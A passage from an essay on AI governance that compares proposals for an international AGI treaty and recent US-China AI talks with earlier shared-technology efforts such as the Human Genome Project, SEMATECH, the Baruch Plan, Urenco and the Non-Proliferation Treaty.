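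The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. On the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue itself has met since September.

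Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Such restrictions could make an agreement harder, because each one gives China another reason to build chips that American inspectors can't track. They could also give Washington something to offer in negotiations. Under the MIRI treaty, members may buy and use AI chips as long as they accept monitoring, so access to chips is one of the main rewards for joining. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

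MIRI's researchers sketch a path to their treaty that begins with measures like these. It includes a secure channel between officials, which the two governments have now agreed to set up. It also includes two steps that the September announcements do not require. Each country would give the other confidential information every year about its most dangerous AI systems and the data centres that run them, and each would announce large training runs in advance.

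## What earlier shared technology projects did to rivalry

Governments and companies have tried inspections, pooled research and joint ownership with technologies other than AI. CERN and Intelsat are examples of joint ownership, but three other cases are more informative about racing: the sequencing of the human genome, the American chipmakers' research consortium SEMATECH, and nuclear energy, where governments tried both sharing and rules. The useful facts in each case are what the participants shared, what the winner stood to gain, whether rivalry fell, and who enforced the terms.

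### Open data and the race for the human genome

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read all three billion letters of human DNA by 2005, using public and charitable money. In February 1996, the heads of its largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post new sequence data on an open website within 24 hours, where American policy had previously allowed six months. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data* records that a second meeting in 1997 reaffirmed these "Bermuda Principles". According to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), funders had turned them into formal policies by early 1998.

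The funders' main sanction was to withhold future grants. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) explains that a laboratory that held back its data could expect this to count against its next grant application. This was a strong threat to university laboratories but had no force against private companies.

In May 1998, the scientist Craig Venter launched the company Celera and promised to sequence the whole human genome within three years. He planned to sell access to the data and file preliminary patents on more than 6,000 genes, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* Within days, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, announced more money for the main British laboratory in the public Human Genome Project. The project then moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and planned to release a rough draft sooner.

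Until then, the public project had aimed for a nearly perfect sequence. Releasing a rough draft first was its closest equivalent to cutting safety, and it did little harm, because the laboratories kept correcting the draft until they declared the sequence complete in April 2003. Their reason for hurrying is more relevant to AI. They thought it would be bad for science if Celera owned the genome. In the 2013 race model's terms, their enmity towards Celera was high, even though they gave away everything they found. An open AI project could race for the same reason if its members feared what a closed rival would do with AGI.

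Openness also helped the public laboratories' rival, Celera. It could download their results every day, but the laboratories could not see Celera's. To assemble a genome, scientists read each stretch several times and fit the overlapping pieces together. Celera's own data covered the genome about five times over, and adding the public data raised this to about eight. Leaders of the public project later argued that Celera's method would have failed without their data, but Celera's scientists denied this.

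The Human Genome Project and Celera discussed merging their work, but the talks broke down over how long Celera could restrict the combined data. On 26 June 2000, they still appeared with President Clinton at the White House to announce that each had a draft, though neither had finished. They published separately in February 2001, in two competing journals. They could share the credit because neither side had to give up much to do so, but they never agreed on who would control the data.

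### What Celera could own

The Bermuda Principles made winning the race to sequence the human genome less valuable, though they didn't prevent it. Celera could charge only for sequences the public project had not yet posted. By 2001, according to Williams, these covered 1,682 of the 27,882 genes now known, or about 6%. The public project was widely expected to post these too by 2003, so Celera could expect its exclusive rights to last two years at most.

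Those two years still had commercial value. Drug companies reportedly paid Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year for its data, and university laboratories paid between $7,500 and $15,000 each. Academics could look up the published genome for free, but commercial users had to negotiate a licence. Venter said that his customers knew the data would soon be free and "didn't want to wait for it". Frontier AI companies are in a similar position, since customers pay them for models that will probably have free equivalents within a year.

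Williams estimated how much these restrictions held back later research. Between 2001 and 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers about how each of Celera's genes affects disease or other traits, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. By 2009, laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others.

This comparison is unfair to Celera, because the public project had sequenced some medically important genes first and left the less promising ones. Williams therefore also compared Celera's genes with each other. The public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier interest in a gene did not predict the year it was resequenced. Papers on each group increased in the year its data became free, but scientists' knowledge of the 2003 group remained about a year behind. Across all her tests,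 Celera's restrictions reduced later research and products by roughly 20–30%.

She did not conclude that the world would have been better off without Celera. If its entry brought the sequencing of the genome forward by two years, the benefit of having the data sooner might have outweighed the loss. The comparison shows only that later research would have benefited if somebody had paid Celera a lump sum to release the data once it had done the work. A government could pay a company to release an AI safety method in the same way. Doing this with a frontier model would be less sensible, because outsiders would use the model to build more capable systems as well as to study its safety.

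### American chipmakers against Japan

In SEMATECH, companies that sold competing products shared research. In the early 1980s, Japanese chipmakers were taking much of the world market, and the US Department of Defense worried about depending on foreign chips. In 1987, fourteen American companies, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, set up a joint laboratory in Austin, Texas, to improve how they made chips. The consortium was a way for American companies to compete harder against Japan, much as a Western AGI project might be for competing against China.

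Irwin and Klenow (1996) report in *High-tech R&D subsidies* that the Pentagon's research agency paid just under half of the roughly $200 million annual budget of Sematech, the US chipmakers' research consortium. A 1984 law had also loosened antitrust restrictions on joint research. Congress extended this law in 1993, and AI laboratories could now use it to protect joint safety research.

SEMATECH's members shared methods for testing equipment, designing factories and finding defects, but kept their chip designs to themselves. About 220 of the laboratory's 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies, for between six and thirty months, and executives said personal contact was the easiest way to pass on what the laboratory had learned. SEMATECH could not sell chips, and it did not limit what members spent on their own research, which remained most of their total research spending.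 Intel and AMD, both founding members, spent years in legal disputes over AMD's right to make versions of Intel's processors.

Outsiders got much less from SEMATECH than members did. SEMATECH rejected Hitachi's American subsidiary in 1988 because it was foreign-owned. At first, equipment makers that had developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year, and members had exclusive use of SEMATECH's knowledge for two years. After complaints, SEMATECH suspended the ban on equipment sales in 1991, and it also dropped the restriction on knowledge. Members could still get new equipment six to nine months before anyone else.

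The fees favoured large companies. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, but at least $1 million and at most $15 million. A company with sales of $50 million therefore paid 2%, while one with $3 billion paid 0.5%. Smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford to join. Critics of an AI slowdown similarly worry that it would favour the leading AI companies.

Companies could leave SEMATECH with two years' notice. Two did so in 1992 and a third in 1993, complaining that it had moved from developing processes for more advanced chips to giving cash to equipment manufacturers. In 1991, SEMATECH spent about $130 million of its $233 million budget on projects with equipment makers, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. The consortium continued, but the departures show how easily members of a voluntary project can leave when its aims change.

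#### Did the members do less research?

Irwin and Klenow tested two explanations for why companies joined SEMATECH. One is that members wanted to commit each other to research that benefits the whole industry, which each would rather let others pay for. In that case, SEMATECH might have increased their total research spending by up to $100 million a year. The other is that members wanted to stop duplicating each other's experiments, in which case their spending should have fallen.

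In a comparison of members with other American chipmakers, based on accounts from 71 companies between 1970 and 1993, membership lowered research spending, including membership fees, by about 1.4% of sales. That was roughly $300 million a year, or 9% of research spending in the sample. This drop supports the second explanation.

The estimate has weaknesses. Only six of the fourteen founding members published accounts that the researchers could use, and companies had chosen whether to join. The method also cannot show whether members spent less or non-members spent more in reaction to SEMATECH. A reassessment, *SEMATECH Revisited*, describes the effect as small and only marginally significant. That seems a little harsh, since the result is statistically significant by the usual test in seven of the eight versions the original paper reports.

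Members may have spent less only because they stopped repeating each other's work. They would then have learned as much as before for less money, so the fall in spending does not show that progress slowed. This explanation fits the theory of pooled research, in which each firm can do less and still progress faster. One of SEMATECH's first priorities was to shrink the lines on a chip from 0.8 to 0.25 microns, so that more circuits would fit. A consortium of AI companies that pooled research on capabilities would probably not slow AI down, even if every member cut its budget.

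The American industry recovered, but Irwin and Klenow caution against giving SEMATECH the credit. The dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and the market was moving from memory chips to microprocessors. They could not tell whether SEMATECH had made its members more productive.

SEMATECH became less nationalistic once the American industry was stronger. It announced an international subsidiary in April 1998 and merged with it in 2000. *Technology Roadmaps for Compound Semiconductors* describes how the industry also opened its planning to other countries and in 1999 produced an international roadmap of what chipmakers would need in the coming years. Competitors can therefore plan their technical progress together over long periods. But the roadmap was meant to keep progress going, and it didn't require any company to make worse chips than it could.

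### The plan for one owner of atomic energy

The first proposal for controlling nuclear weapons was much like MAGIC. In March 1946, a group led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence.

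The group preferred ownership to inspection because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. Inspectors would have to guess what each government meant to do with its plants if every country had them. If only the authority could have such plants, any national plant would be a breach, whatever its purpose, and other countries would have time to react. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the report relied on openness and cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union instead of immediate punishment.

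Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, made it tougher. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet Union proposed instead that countries first ban and destroy their atomic weapons and then set up controls.

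Each plan's order of steps left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have let in inspectors and given up its own programme while only the United States had bombs, and the Americans would have kept the knowledge of how to build them. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some. Better inspections would have reduced the risk to the United States under the Soviet plan, but not the risk to the Soviet Union under the American plan.

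In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Security Council could not act without Soviet agreement. Talks continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the commission dissolved in 1952.

Historians disagree about how much either side wanted an agreement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* called the plan an early and serious attempt at international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) were more sceptical, concluding in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that radical schemes can win support that is broad but weak and cynical. A government that expects its rival to refuse can support an ambitious plan without expecting to have to carry it out. Declarations in favour of a joint AGI project would be better evidence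 that governments want one if those governments had also given something up.

In the blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), Signore Galilei applies this history to AI and suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The record since 1946 supports this for nuclear energy, where countries did adopt partial measures. It is less clear that they would be enough for AGI if a single failure could be irreversible.

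### Sharing reactors in return for a promise

In December 1953, President Eisenhower offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear energy through a programme called Atoms for Peace. The United States and its allies supplied research reactors, materials and training, and the recipients promised not to make weapons. The programme led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957.

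Countries could use shared civilian nuclear technology to make explosives, as India did. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water needed to run it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier required international inspections of the reactor. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's used fuel and exploded a nuclear device in 1974. It insisted that the explosion was peaceful and that it had therefore kept its promise.

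The promise was vague enough for India to interpret in its own favour, and nobody had the right to check whether India kept it. An AI agreement could easily repeat both faults. OpenAI's pledge to help a careful rival is vague in the same way.

In response, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter export conditions. But the explosion had already made a regional race worse. It spurred Pakistan's weapons programme and led a Pakistani engineer working in the Netherlands to start copying secret blueprints, according to Physics Today's *the gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*.

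### Urenco and the stolen blueprints

The engineer was Abdul Qadeer Khan, and the blueprints belonged to Urenco, a joint project of the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and West Germany. The three countries had agreed in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo to develop gas centrifuges together. These machines spin uranium gas very fast to separate out the lighter atoms that sustain a nuclear reaction. This process, called enrichment, can produce fuel for power stations or, if taken much further, material for a bomb.

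Urenco, the uranium enrichment company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, worked well for its members. They shared the cost of a difficult technology and no longer depended on American fuel. Each government could see what the others were doing, which mattered because many Europeans were nervous about a West German enrichment industry. Neither West Germany nor the Netherlands built a nuclear bomb. But all three countries were already allies, so Urenco had much less hostility to overcome than an AI project that included the United States and China would.

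A committee of the three governments supervised the project, and international inspectors checked the plants. According to Carnegie Endowment (2013), the treaty's rules on non-proliferation, inspections and protecting information would still apply if the governments sold their shares. The Netherlands agreed in 2013 to sell its shares on certain conditions. A joint AI project would need similar rules if its members might one day want to sell it.

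The rules did not stop a subcontractor's employee from taking the technology. In May 1972, Khan joined a Dutch company that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. According to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005), he visited the advanced enrichment plant at Almelo within a week. Nonproarchive's *Part 1* (2021) calls it almost incomprehensible that a foreigner could get such access nearly by accident, especially since the United States had pressed the Dutch in the 1960s to classify centrifuge technology for fear of exactly this. Khan took what he had learned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and built an enrichment plant there.

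Khan later sold the technology to others. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*, Dutch officials told their parliament that it had apparently reached Libya and North Korea, and Iran was already known to have it. A Dutch court convicted Khan, but an appeals court overturned the verdict.

Urenco therefore reduced rivalry among its three members but indirectly increased it elsewhere, because of a single careless supplier in one member country. A joint AI project with nine founding governments would have many more suppliers to watch.

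### The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and combined sharing with rules. Reuters' *Factbox-What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) lists its three aims: stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, guaranteeing members' right to peaceful nuclear energy, and having the five original nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) take steps towards disarming. All other members promise not to build nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections of their nuclear material.

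Supporters can point to how few countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. There are nine today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined and left. But nobody knows how many countries would have built weapons without the treaty. Some, such as South Korea and Taiwan, gave up their programmes largely because the United States protected them and threatened to stop.

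Inspections worked best when a government wanted to prove that it had nothing to hide. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. IAEA inspectors then checked its records and nuclear material with the help of South African officials. The same year, Argentina and Brazil, former nuclear rivals, set up a joint agency to inspect each other's plants. By then the two countries were in something like an assurance game, where evidence of what the other was doing was more useful to each than threats.

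Iraq was a member of the treaty and passed its inspections while running a secret weapons programme. Inspectors had been checking the sites that Iraq declared, and they discovered the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places, but countries can choose whether to accept it.

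North Korea built a bomb even though inspectors had detected its cheating. Samples they took in 1992 did not match what the government had declared. Years of negotiations and sanctions followed, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA can report a breach to the Security Council, but the five original nuclear powers still have the veto there that Baruch wanted to remove.

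#### What happened to inspections in Iran

The most recent test of the treaty is going badly. In June 2025, the United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites, destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). It also has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of which was close to weapons grade. In the three months before the IAEA's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only one Iranian site, an undamaged power plant.

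The attack also stopped an imminent inspection. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors were due to visit a newly declared Iranian facility on 13 June 2025, the day the strikes began (Gokmen, 2026, *Iran says US not complying with nuclear non-proliferation treaty*).

This matters for MIRI's draft AI treaty, which would let members attack data centres as a last resort. Air strikes can set a programme back by destroying its buildings, but may leave everyone knowing less about what survived. That would be an even bigger problem with AI, because a government could copy its model weights and move them before an attack.

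Iran may also leave the treaty. In September 2026, Western governments proposed reporting it to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Reuters. Later that month, Iran's parliament was preparing a bill to withdraw, according to *Скорого выхода Ирана из ДНЯО ожидать не следует. И вот почему* (Мельникова, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia. The article said that Iran was unlikely to leave soon and that Russia and China opposed withdrawal. Iran would be the second country to leave, after North Korea.

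Iran says the United States has also broken the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by keeping thousands of warheads. Iran's own conduct makes it a poor judge, but many countries without nuclear weapons share the complaint. The treaty did not stop the arms race between the countries that already had the bomb. The world's stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads. It later fell mainly because of separate agreements between Washington and Moscow and the end of the Cold War. An AI treaty that let today's leaders keep their frontier models and stopped everyone else would probably cause the same resentment, and it would not restrain the race among those leaders, which is the most dangerous part.

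### The cases compared

| | What participants shared | The prize | Did rivalry fall? | Who enforced the terms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | DNA data, within a day | Credit, patents and data sales | No, but the winner could own less | Funders, through grants |
| SEMATECH | Research on making chips | Sales, especially against Japan | No clear sign of it | The consortium, through its by-laws |
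| Baruch Plan | Nothing, as it was never adopted | Nuclear weapons and energy | No | Nobody |
| Atoms for Peace | Reactors, materials and training | Nuclear energy, and a route to weapons | No, and it rose in South Asia | Suppliers, often weakly |
| Urenco | Centrifuge technology | Reactor fuel | Yes, among its members | Three governments and inspectors |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Peaceful nuclear technology | Security and prestige | Partly, as fewer countries sought weapons | The IAEA and the Security Council |

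Sharing did not end rivalry with outsiders in any of these cases. Celera, Japan's chipmakers and Pakistan were all outside the sharing arrangements and had made no commitments. The rules of the Non-Proliferation Treaty covered many more countries, but they worked poorly against governments determined to have a bomb.

### Where the comparisons with AI break down

The prize was much smaller for the genome and for chips than it would be for AGI. If a hundred drug companies had each paid Celera its top price of $15 million a year, it would have earned $1.5 billion a year, a small fraction of Anthropic's revenue in 2026. Nobody thought that finishing the genome first would let a company or country dominate the world, so limiting what the winner could own removed much of the reward. The same limits might remove much less of the reward in an AI race if the winner also gained military power. Nuclear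 weapons are a closer comparison because they brought military power, but the second country to get the bomb could deter the first, and the runner-up in a race to AGI may or may not be able to do that.

AI is also easier to copy than nuclear technology. Pakistan needed years of work and a network of foreign suppliers to turn Khan's blueprints into a working plant, but someone who stole a frontier model's weights could use the model as soon as they had enough chips to run it. AI is closer to the genome in how easily it can be copied. Celera would send its genome data to researchers on a free DVD if they agreed not to pass it on. It could rely on contracts because its customers were companies and universities that it could sue, but a contract would not stop a foreign intelligence service.

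When Baruch offered to hand over American nuclear plants in 1946, he was offering the government's own property, because governments controlled nuclear technology almost completely. Private companies own most frontier AI, so an American president who wanted to put it under international control would first have to buy out, nationalise or regulate several of the world's richest companies. The genome project and SEMATECH are better guides to dealing with private companies. Celera did not have to follow the public genome project's rules, and SEMATECH attracted companies with subsidies and legal protection but let them leave.

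Inspectors can also detect nuclear material more easily than AI research. Enriching uranium takes special plants that leave traces in dust, and earthquake monitors can pick up an underground nuclear test. AI chips are ordinary commercial products that companies use by the million, and a training run leaves no similar trace.

People also had a warning about nuclear weapons that they may not get about AGI. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that atomic bombs had destroyed two cities before governments tried to control nuclear weapons. The Hugging Face attack was a warning too, but it killed nobody, and a government that doubts the danger can treat it as an ordinary security failure.

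Finally, the limits in a nuclear agreement stay useful for longer than limits on computing power would. The IAEA has assumed for decades that a bomb takes about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, but a computing limit would have to keep falling as algorithms improved.
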